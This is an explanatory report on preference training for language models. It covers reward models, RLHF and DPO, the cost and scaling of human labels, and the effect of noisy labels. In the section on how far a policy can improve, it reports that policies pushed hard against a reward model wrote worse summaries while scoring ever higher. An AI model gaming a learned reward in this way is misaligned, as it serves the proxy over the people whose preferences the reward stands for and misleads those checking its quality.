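# Can better preference data replace more human labels in aligning language models?

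## How does a language model learn from human preferences?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers, which produces the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. In preference training, which comes next, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model, called the policy, to make it more likely to write the sort of answer they chose. One practical reason to ask for comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

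Each comparison still takes a person time, and the larger human-labelled datasets contain more than a hundred thousand of them. Researchers therefore ask whether improving the data could replace collecting more labels. Following one pair through the whole process helps show what such improvements might change.

### From the annotator's screen to a stored record

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as preferred.

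*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two possible replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strong each preference was. The team used these ratings only to leave out the pairs with the weakest preferences, and gave the remaining pairs equal weight.

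A preference dataset is a long list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). It usually doesn't record how long the annotator hesitated or why they chose one answer over the other.

### From the record to a reward

Learning from these triples requires some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

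$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, an unobserved number that measures how good answer $y$ is as a reply to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

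Suppose that GPT-4's answer has a reward of 2 and "Jacob Zuma" a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that annotators choose GPT-4's answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. At a difference of 1, 27 labels in 100 should favour the worse answer. Such a label is therefore not necessarily a mistake, which makes label noise (labels that people would take back on reflection) hard to detect.

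The basic formula uses the same reward function for everyone. Liu and colleagues list this as one of its weaknesses, because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Its builders typically take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts tokens, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's weights, $\phi$, to make this loss as small as possible:

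$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its triples, and the logarithm is natural. The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label that the annotator gave. If the network scores the two South African answers equally, the loss on this pair is 0.69. If it puts Ramaphosa ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it puts Zuma ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training on the pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability of the label. That strength is 0.27 when Ramaphosa is ahead by 1 and 0.73 when Zuma is ahead by 1. Pairs that the network already gets right therefore change its scores little, while a pair with a wrong label pushes them strongly in the wrong direction.

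The policy then trains against the reward model. In the usual set-up, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers resembling those it was trained on. Without it the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

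### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a second network and a reinforcement learning loop that keeps sampling new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model without either. Most of the experiments on preference data build on this method, known as DPO.

For any reward function $r$, the objective above has an exact best policy:

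$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model, and make each answer more or less likely according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula looks useless in practice. But it can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

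$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains for each answer is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$, which depends only on the policy in training and the reference model:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

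The DPO loss is the reward-model loss again, with this implicit reward in the place of a separate network's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms for the pair are zero, the predicted probability of the label is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. One training step raises the probability of GPT-4's answer and lowers that of "Jacob Zuma". The step is weighted more heavily the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected answer. The weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.27 when the implicit reward for GPT-4's answer is 1 higher than that for "Jacob Zuma". Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

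If $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, a difference of 1 means that the policy's odds of writing the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this shift is a factor of only about 1.22 per token when spread over fifty tokens.

Training on a preference pair changes weights that the model also uses to answer every other prompt. The labels are meant to improve those other answers too, but they can also make them worse, because what carries over depends on what the model learned from the pair.

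In the original recipe, the two answers come from the reference model. In practice, people often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. If the SFT model that wrote the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to that model. Answers from the current version of the policy are called on-policy data.

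### What a single label leaves out

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if both values were equally likely beforehand. When a good reward model already gives one answer a 73% chance of being chosen, the label carries about 0.84 bits on average. At 95%, it carries about 0.29 bits. The labels on Anthropic's roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons therefore contain less than 15 kilobytes of human judgment. The prompts and answers take up far more space, but machines wrote most of that text.

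The label also doesn't include the reason for the preference, which matters at least as much as how little information it carries. GPT-4's answer names the right person, unlike "Jacob Zuma", but it is also longer, uses full sentences, mentions when its information dates from and suggests checking elsewhere. A preference for any of these features could explain the label. The simplest kind of reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of features, around 4,000 of them if they come from a language model with seven or eight billion parameters. Training on this pair changes each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature, so the model learns to reward length and hedging as well as accuracy. Only other pairs can separate these features, such as one in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one.

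*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares learning from preference labels with how people interpret each other's choices. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume that Brown's small classes influenced the choice and its earlier place in the alphabet did not. Bradley–Terry training over a common set of features lacks this background knowledge, so it treats all the differences as equally plausible causes. The problem is worst for close pairs. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) observe that an annotator may prefer a longer answer in one case because it is thorough and a shorter one in the next because it is concise, so a model that isn't given the reasons may learn the wrong cue.

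*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that labels omit both the reasons for a preference and its strength. Adding detail to labels helps only if the learning method can use it. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can significantly improve the ranking that a statistician recovers from them.

### The datasets and yardsticks that recur

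Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons (HH) are the main human-labelled set. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, so anyone training a harmless model on it has to reverse the labels first. The team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Partway through data collection, roughly 20 prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the data, so HH reflects the preferences of rather few people.

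The preference labels in UltraFeedback come from AI. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a "binarized" version made for DPO, which needs pairs. The answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The quality gap between the two can therefore be large or tiny, but the binary label doesn't record its size. Orca DPO Pairs, another common dataset, also takes its preferences from AI models.

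Researchers mostly report the effect on a policy as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or another language model) prefers its answer to that of a named opponent, such as the SFT model. AlpacaEval is a standardized win rate over 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models by whether they score the chosen answer above the rejected one on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly requires them to pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%.

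### What a fixed budget can buy

If a team has 50,000 human-labelled pairs and money for 10,000 more, the obvious choice is to buy them, and any alternative has to work better than that.

The team could also spend the money on the pairs it already has. It could clean them by finding labels that look wrong and correcting or dropping them. It could select the pairs that seem most useful and train only on those. Or it could add a rationale to each pair, which is a short text, written by a person or a language model, explaining why the chosen answer is better.

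Human annotators don't have to label random pairs. Active learning selects pairs by how much their labels should help. Liu and colleagues derive the basic rule from the Bradley–Terry model: a comparison is informative when the two answers differ a lot in their features and it is still uncertain which one will be preferred. Another option is to have an AI model do the labelling, and perhaps to keep the human budget for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

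Teams can combine these options and compare them by their saving factor, the number of ordinary labelled pairs needed to match one that has had the extra treatment. At a factor of 3, 10,000 treated pairs are as good as 30,000 untreated ones. The factor leaves out the cost of the treatment, and it can mislead about what the team saves. For example, selecting the best fifth of a dataset after people have labelled all of it makes training cheaper, but the annotators have already done the work. Selection reduces the labelling bill only if the team can do it before the labelling, or can apply what it learned when buying the next batch.

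## What does another batch of human labels cost, and what does it buy?

Suppose the team with 50,000 labelled pairs buys 10,000 more. At recent prices for crowd work, the new labels would cost between $830 and $10,000. If returns follow a pattern OpenAI measured in 2020, the labels would raise the accuracy of the team's reward model by about 0.3 percentage points. Both estimates are rough, but work on the existing data is a better use of the money only if it raises accuracy more per dollar.

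### What a label costs

Papers seldom state what they paid for a preference comparison, so the best recent price data come from simpler tasks. In the hate-speech study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers recruited through Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, or $0.083 per label. At the study's pay rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, that covers 25 seconds of work per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled the full pool of almost 26,000 comments for $28, or about $0.001 per label.

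Other tasks cost more, and AI labels aren't always cheaper than human ones. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers marked which aspects of something a text praises or criticises. Three workers labelled each example for a total of £0.41, or about $0.18 per worker. If each example takes 10,000 tokens, labelling it with a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025. GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36, twice as much as one worker.

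Teams also pay for labels that they then throw away. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. A hundred labels cost $40.98, but the researchers used only some of them, so a hundred usable labels cost $93.33. Labels from carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per hundred, less than the usable labels from crowdworkers.

A preference comparison probably takes longer than any of these tasks, since the annotator has to read a prompt and two answers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons of short summaries, which took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took two to five minutes and would cost $0.37 to $0.93 at $12 an hour. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses a similar range of $0.50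 to $1.00 for a human-annotated example, although the estimate behind it dates from 2021. So $0.50 is a reasonable working price for a crowdworker's comparison. The same paper puts an LLM's annotation at $0.001 to $0.01.

Expert labels are harder to price. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives no prices, but reports that its experts needed several hours just to refine existing labels. It adds that large-scale expert annotation from scratch would be costly and hard to staff. For example, a specialist who earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to check two technical answers would cost $10 per comparison, twenty times the crowd price.

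Training on a pair costs very little by comparison. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is less than $0.0002 per example, so training on fewer pairs saves almost nothing. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

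### What a doubling buys

Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the share of held-out comparisons that the model predicted correctly by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 points.

If each doubling of the data brings the same gain, each additional point costs more than the last. At $0.50 a label, going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons costs $4,000. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 costs $32,000 for the same 1.1 points, if the pattern holds. It can't continue forever, because people disagree about which summary is better. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of comparisons, and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy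 of a single human.

Other early measurements are of the same order. When OpenAI later trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser, its reward model gained about 1.8 points per doubling. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm here, but elsewhere it puts $\log(64)$ at about 4.2, which matches the natural logarithm. If the formula uses the same base, doubling the data adds $0.015 \times 0.693 \approx 0.0104$, or 1.04 percentage points. With base 10, it would add 0.45 points.

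The formula does not carry over to other data. When Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons instead, they saw a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which made simple predictions difficult. All these numbers come from models built between 2020 and 2022, so they are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to how a current model will perform.

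Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that the gain from more data depends quite strongly on the dataset. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, user votes from a public chatbot arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 30,000 pairs on safety. PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the model. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones.

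HH was much more redundant than SafeRLHF. A reward model needed only 10 to 25% of HH to reach 95% of the accuracy it had with the whole set, while SafeRLHF required at least half. The rest of HH can still improve accuracy noticeably. If the final accuracy is 70%, the missing 5% is 3.5 points, or about three doublings of the data at 1.1 points each. Going from an eighth of the dataset to all of it also takes three doublings, so the result is roughly what a logarithmic curve predicts. A team that wants those 3.5 points still needs the other seven-eighths of the data, or a substitute that raises accuracy as much.

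Those gains are for held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, whose prompts come from elsewhere, Shen and colleagues found that adding data often didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback led on chat, HH on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety at every sample size, and in one comparison 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH. They recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much training on the whole set improves results over training on a random 10 to 25% of it. Buyers need that number to tell whether more of the same data is worth having.

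The results for DPO are less regular. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets (Orca, UltraFeedback and a smaller conversational set) and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the 67,248 pairs. They measured how much more often a judge preferred the trained model to the original than the reverse. This margin generally grew with the data but dipped at 60%, and one of the three runs looked quite different from the other two. With so few runs, the dip may be sampling noise.

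They got a best margin of 8.3 points with UltraFeedback alone, which supplied 50,880 training pairs, and 19.1 points with the full pool, which had only a third more pairs. If the margin grew logarithmically with the amount of data, a third more pairs would add less than half the gain from doubling the data, so most of the difference presumably came from the mix of sources.

The largest public experiment uses labels that nobody had to buy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them, and found that the returns depend on what the test measures:

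- When the rejected answer contained a planted error or missed the point, the test loss fell as a power law, by a steady percentage with each doubling of the data, at every model size.
- When the question had a checkable answer, as in mathematics or coding, mainly the larger models improved in this way.
- When the test recorded the subjective preferences of a limited number of people or AI models, more data brought no clear trend.

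Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the lack of a trend. Their models gave less weight to length and polish as training went on, while some of the subjective tests reward both. If so, millions of additional votes won't teach a model what a particular group of annotators likes, and a team that wants to match that group's preferences has to ask its members.

Models that first trained on forum votes did better after fine-tuning on purchased human preference sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The gains were above 5% on many subtasks, and above 10% on some when preference data was limited. Results also varied by forum. With 800,000 pairs from each, a model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

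### How far the policy can improve

The purpose of a reward model is to train a better policy, but a more accurate reward model does not always produce one. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with increasing pressure to score well on their reward model. Human labellers found that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Under enough pressure, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. The benefit of more labels therefore depends on how strongly the policy is optimized to score well on the reward model trained on them.

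Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put both quantities into one law. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, which caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, the gain in true reward obeys roughly

$$\Delta \lesssim s\,\sqrt{2\,\min\{\log(pM),\,K\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of different answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If comparisons generalize well from one prompt to another, $p$ is high. The logarithm is natural.

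The square root of a logarithm arises whenever someone picks the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 lies 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. For $N$ draws, the figure approaches $\sqrt{2\log N}$ as $N$ grows. Each further gain requires a much larger search because very good answers are so rare.

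The number of comparisons limits this search because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in the model, give no information about any others. No algorithm using these labels can do better on average than picking the best relevant answer among those $2M$. The divergence budget sets a separate limit. A policy that always returns the best of $N$ samples diverges from the reference by a little less than $\log N$, so a budget of $K$ allows a search through roughly $e^K$ answers.

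The smaller of these limits decides the outcome, so a practical rule is to increase $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. A team that buys labels but keeps the policy close to the reference wastes part of what it bought. If it lets the policy move further from the reference without buying labels, it risks the decline that Stiennon and colleagues observed.

The formula is an upper bound, and Aouad and colleagues show that a dataset can come close to it. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once, and rank the answers by their share of wins. Since $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is about half of $\log M$, this comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound when $M$ is large, even if the labels follow the noisy Bradley–Terry model.

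The researchers replaced the human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average true reward each model reached.

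For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak ($R^2 = 0.992$), compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. In another run, the 70B model sampled its labels at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. The fit was slightly looser, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller models, but the curve kept the same shape.

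These results rule out steady linear returns, at least in this setting, but the evidence for the square root is less firm than its fit of 0.992 would imply, because a plain $\log M$ reached 0.990 on the same data. The logarithm fitted slightly better in the noisy runs with the smallest model, and the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The difference hardly matters to a team deciding on a budget, since both curves flatten quickly.

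A bigger limitation of the design is that the datasets grew by adding whole prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest covered just two prompts and the largest 1,000. UltraFeedback, by contrast, spreads its answers over almost 64,000 prompts. Another 10,000 labels could bring different returns if each were on a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work both tests with human preferences and the case where earlier labels determine which pairs to label next.

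Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, and its square root by about 12%. At $0.50 a label, the extra 90,000 labels cost $45,000. The reward may not rise by exactly 12%, because the fitted curves include a constant and a small $p$ makes the early part of the curve steeper. With $p = 0.01$, the same increase in $M$ raises the theoretical bound by about 22%.

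### Turning saving factors into quality

On a curve this flat, a modest improvement in quality is worth a great many labels. If each doubling of the dataset adds $g$ points of accuracy, then a treatment with saving factor $k$ is worth

$$g \log_2 k \ \text{points}, \qquad \text{and a gain of } d \text{ points corresponds to } k = 2^{d/g}.$$

Researchers have reported factors of about 3 and 40 for explanations written by language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which selects the pairs to label and has an LLM label them, reports a factor of about 6. At 1.1 points per doubling, factors of 3, 6 and 40 would add 1.7, 2.8 and 5.9 points. The law of Aouad and colleagues gives similarly small steps. For a team with 10,000 comparisons, the same factors would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 6, 9 and 18%.

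Reports that a method "needs 3 times fewer labels" and that it "improves accuracy by 1.7 points" can therefore describe the same result. The saving factor sounds more impressive, but it also depends on how steep the ordinary curve is. A gain of 2 points corresponds to a factor of 3.5 if doubling the labels adds 1.1 points, but only 1.3 if doubling them adds 4.7, the highest rate Shen and colleagues found for SafeRLHF. If the ordinary curve is nearly flat, almost any improvement gives an enormous factor. If the curve dips, as in Bernardelle and Demartini's DPO experiment, several dataset sizes may match the treated model, and the factor then has no single value.

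Small measurement errors in accuracy also become large errors in the saving factor. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If each doubling of the labels adds 1.1 points, that error multiplies or divides the saving factor by about 2.5, so an apparent factor of 3 could easily be 1.2 or 7.

A factor measured at one dataset size may not hold at another either. It stays constant only if the curves for treated and untreated pairs rise at the same rate. If the treatment mainly teaches the model something it would have learned from a few thousand more labels, the curves converge and the factor shrinks towards 1. A team with 50,000 pairs should be careful with a factor from an experiment with 1,000.

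### When it pays to treat a pair

Let $c$ be the price of a label and $t$ the cost of treating one pair, for example by checking it or adding an explanation. A new pair with treatment costs $c + t$. The $k$ ordinary pairs that would do the same work cost $kc$. Treatment is cheaper when $c + t < kc$, that is, when

$$t < (k-1)\,c$$

By the same rule, treating a pair the team already owns is worth $k-1$ additional ordinary pairs, which would cost $(k-1)c$. The table shows the most a team should pay per pair at three label prices: the price of a hate-speech label, the working price for a crowd comparison, and the illustrative price for an expert comparison.

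| Saving factor | Worth at 1.1 points per doubling | Limit with $0.083 labels | Limit with $0.50 labels | Limit with $10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | $0.17 | $1.00 | $20 |
| 6 | 2.8 points | $0.42 | $2.50 | $50 |
| 40 | 5.9 points | $3.24 | $19.50 | $390 |

When a language model does the treatment, the price is rarely an obstacle. At one cent per pair and $0.50 per label, treatment saves money if the saving factor exceeds 1.02. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, at $0.36 per pair, saves money above a factor of 1.72. It is uncertain whether the factor exceeds 1 on the team's own data.

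Human treatment is less clearly worth the money. If an annotator needs three extra minutes to write a reason for each choice, that adds $0.60 per label at $12 an hour. With $0.50 labels, this saves money if it cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 3, but not by a factor of 2. The label price $c$ should also include the cost of discarded work. In the pronoun task, this raised the price of a usable label from $0.41 to $0.93, which more than doubles what a team could afford to spend on treating each one.

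The calculation changes if the alternative is more AI labels, which can cost a cent or less each. An explanation from the same model costs at least as much to generate as another label, so the saving factor has to exceed 2 before explanations save any money. With one-cent labels and a $0.36 treatment, it has to exceed 37. Many experiments on preference data measure their saving factors with AI labels, so the labels they saved were nearly free. Those factors matter financially only if they carry over to human labels.

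The rule also leaves out fixed costs. If building and checking a cleaning pipeline takes $5,000 of a researcher's time, that adds $0.10 per pair for a dataset of 50,000 pairs but $2.50 per pair for one of 2,000. The added cost per pair is therefore highest for small datasets, where an extra label is also worth the most.

For the team with 50,000 pairs, 10,000 new labels at $0.50 each cost $5,000. The same money would pay for $0.10 of work on each existing pair. By the rule, that work beats the new labels if its saving factor is above 1.2, which is a gain of about 0.3 points of accuracy. This threshold is low, but a test set of 1,000 pairs is far too small to show whether the team has met it.

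## How much do wrong and inconsistent labels cost, and can cleaning recover it?

The team with 50,000 pairs could spend its $5,000 on finding and fixing wrong labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many labels are wrong, but no preference dataset comes with a set of correct labels to check against. Researchers usually measure agreement instead, by having several people judge the same pairs and counting how often they make the same choice.

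### How often annotators agree

Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement among the annotators of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The researchers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed at the same rate. People choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues looked at why people disagree in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). They had eight public reward models score the pairs in HH. None of the models agreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on a further 18.7%. Three annotators then judged 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and explained each choice. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4).

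Some labels were careless. One HH user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the label favours a reply that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a bed and toys. Among pairs where all eight reward models and most annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% were mistakes of this kind. So mistakes obvious enough for every reward model to detect probably make up less than 5% of HH, although that estimate is based on a sample of 40 pairs.

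Mistakes accounted for only 2% of the disagreements among the three annotators. In 28%, the prompt left too much open. For example, if a traveller mentions no interests, a shopping trip and a visit to the zoo are equally good suggestions. In 37%, the annotators saw the same strengths and faults but differed on how much they mattered, which tends to happen when two answers are nearly equal. In 29%, they wanted different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question.

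Differences in taste also show up in larger datasets. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label. They estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while the group as a whole strongly prefers lists. More careful annotators would still disagree about format.

### What a random error costs

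Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. Write each label as +1 if the annotator chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second. If people slightly prefer the first answer, the labels average a small positive number, $m$. When a share $e$ of the labels flips at random, the average falls to $(1-e)m - em = (1-2e)m$. The scatter of individual labels stays about the same, and averaging $n$ labels shrinks it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of signal to scatter is therefore proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$, and making up for the flips takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. Measured in clean labels, one noisy label is worth

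$$(1-2e)^2$$

A label is worth $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of a clean one at a 25% error rate, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ at 10%. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 10% therefore makes the same data worth about 2.6 times as much. For the team with 50,000 pairs, that would be equivalent to buying another 78,000 labels of the old quality, which would cost $39,000.

The formula holds for pairs of answers that are close in quality. Label errors remove more information when one answer is clearly better. If 95% of clean labels would favour one answer, a label with a 25% chance of error provides only about 6% as much evidence about the difference in reward as a clean label.

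Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of $e$. Two annotators who err independently agree on a share $A = 1 - 2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, and each label is worth $2A - 1$ clean ones. At 73% agreement, $e$ is 16% and a label is worth 0.46 clean ones. This estimate counts every disagreement as an error, so it overstates the damage wherever people differ in taste.

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets at random. By the formula, this left the data with only 16% of their value. Yet in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its accuracy. The flat learning curve explains most of this. The loss is like halving the dataset 2.6 times, which at 1.1 points per halving would lower accuracy by 2.9 points, so a model with 70% accuracy would keep about 96% of it. But in the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH kept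 only 78.9% of its accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the damage, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. As more labels were flipped, the differences in reward shrank and the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Smaller differences influence the policy less unless the team also lowers the penalty weight $\beta$.

Trained policies can lose more. In the table below, *On Symmetric Losses* is short for *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), which averages ten runs. *Unbiased Alignment* is short for *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which measures win rates against the SFT model. TL;DR is a set of summary comparisons. The sigmoid loss and Dr.DPO are variants of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

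| Study and data | Training method | Win rate with no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Symmetric Losses*, HH | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| *On Symmetric Losses*, HH | Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, HH | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
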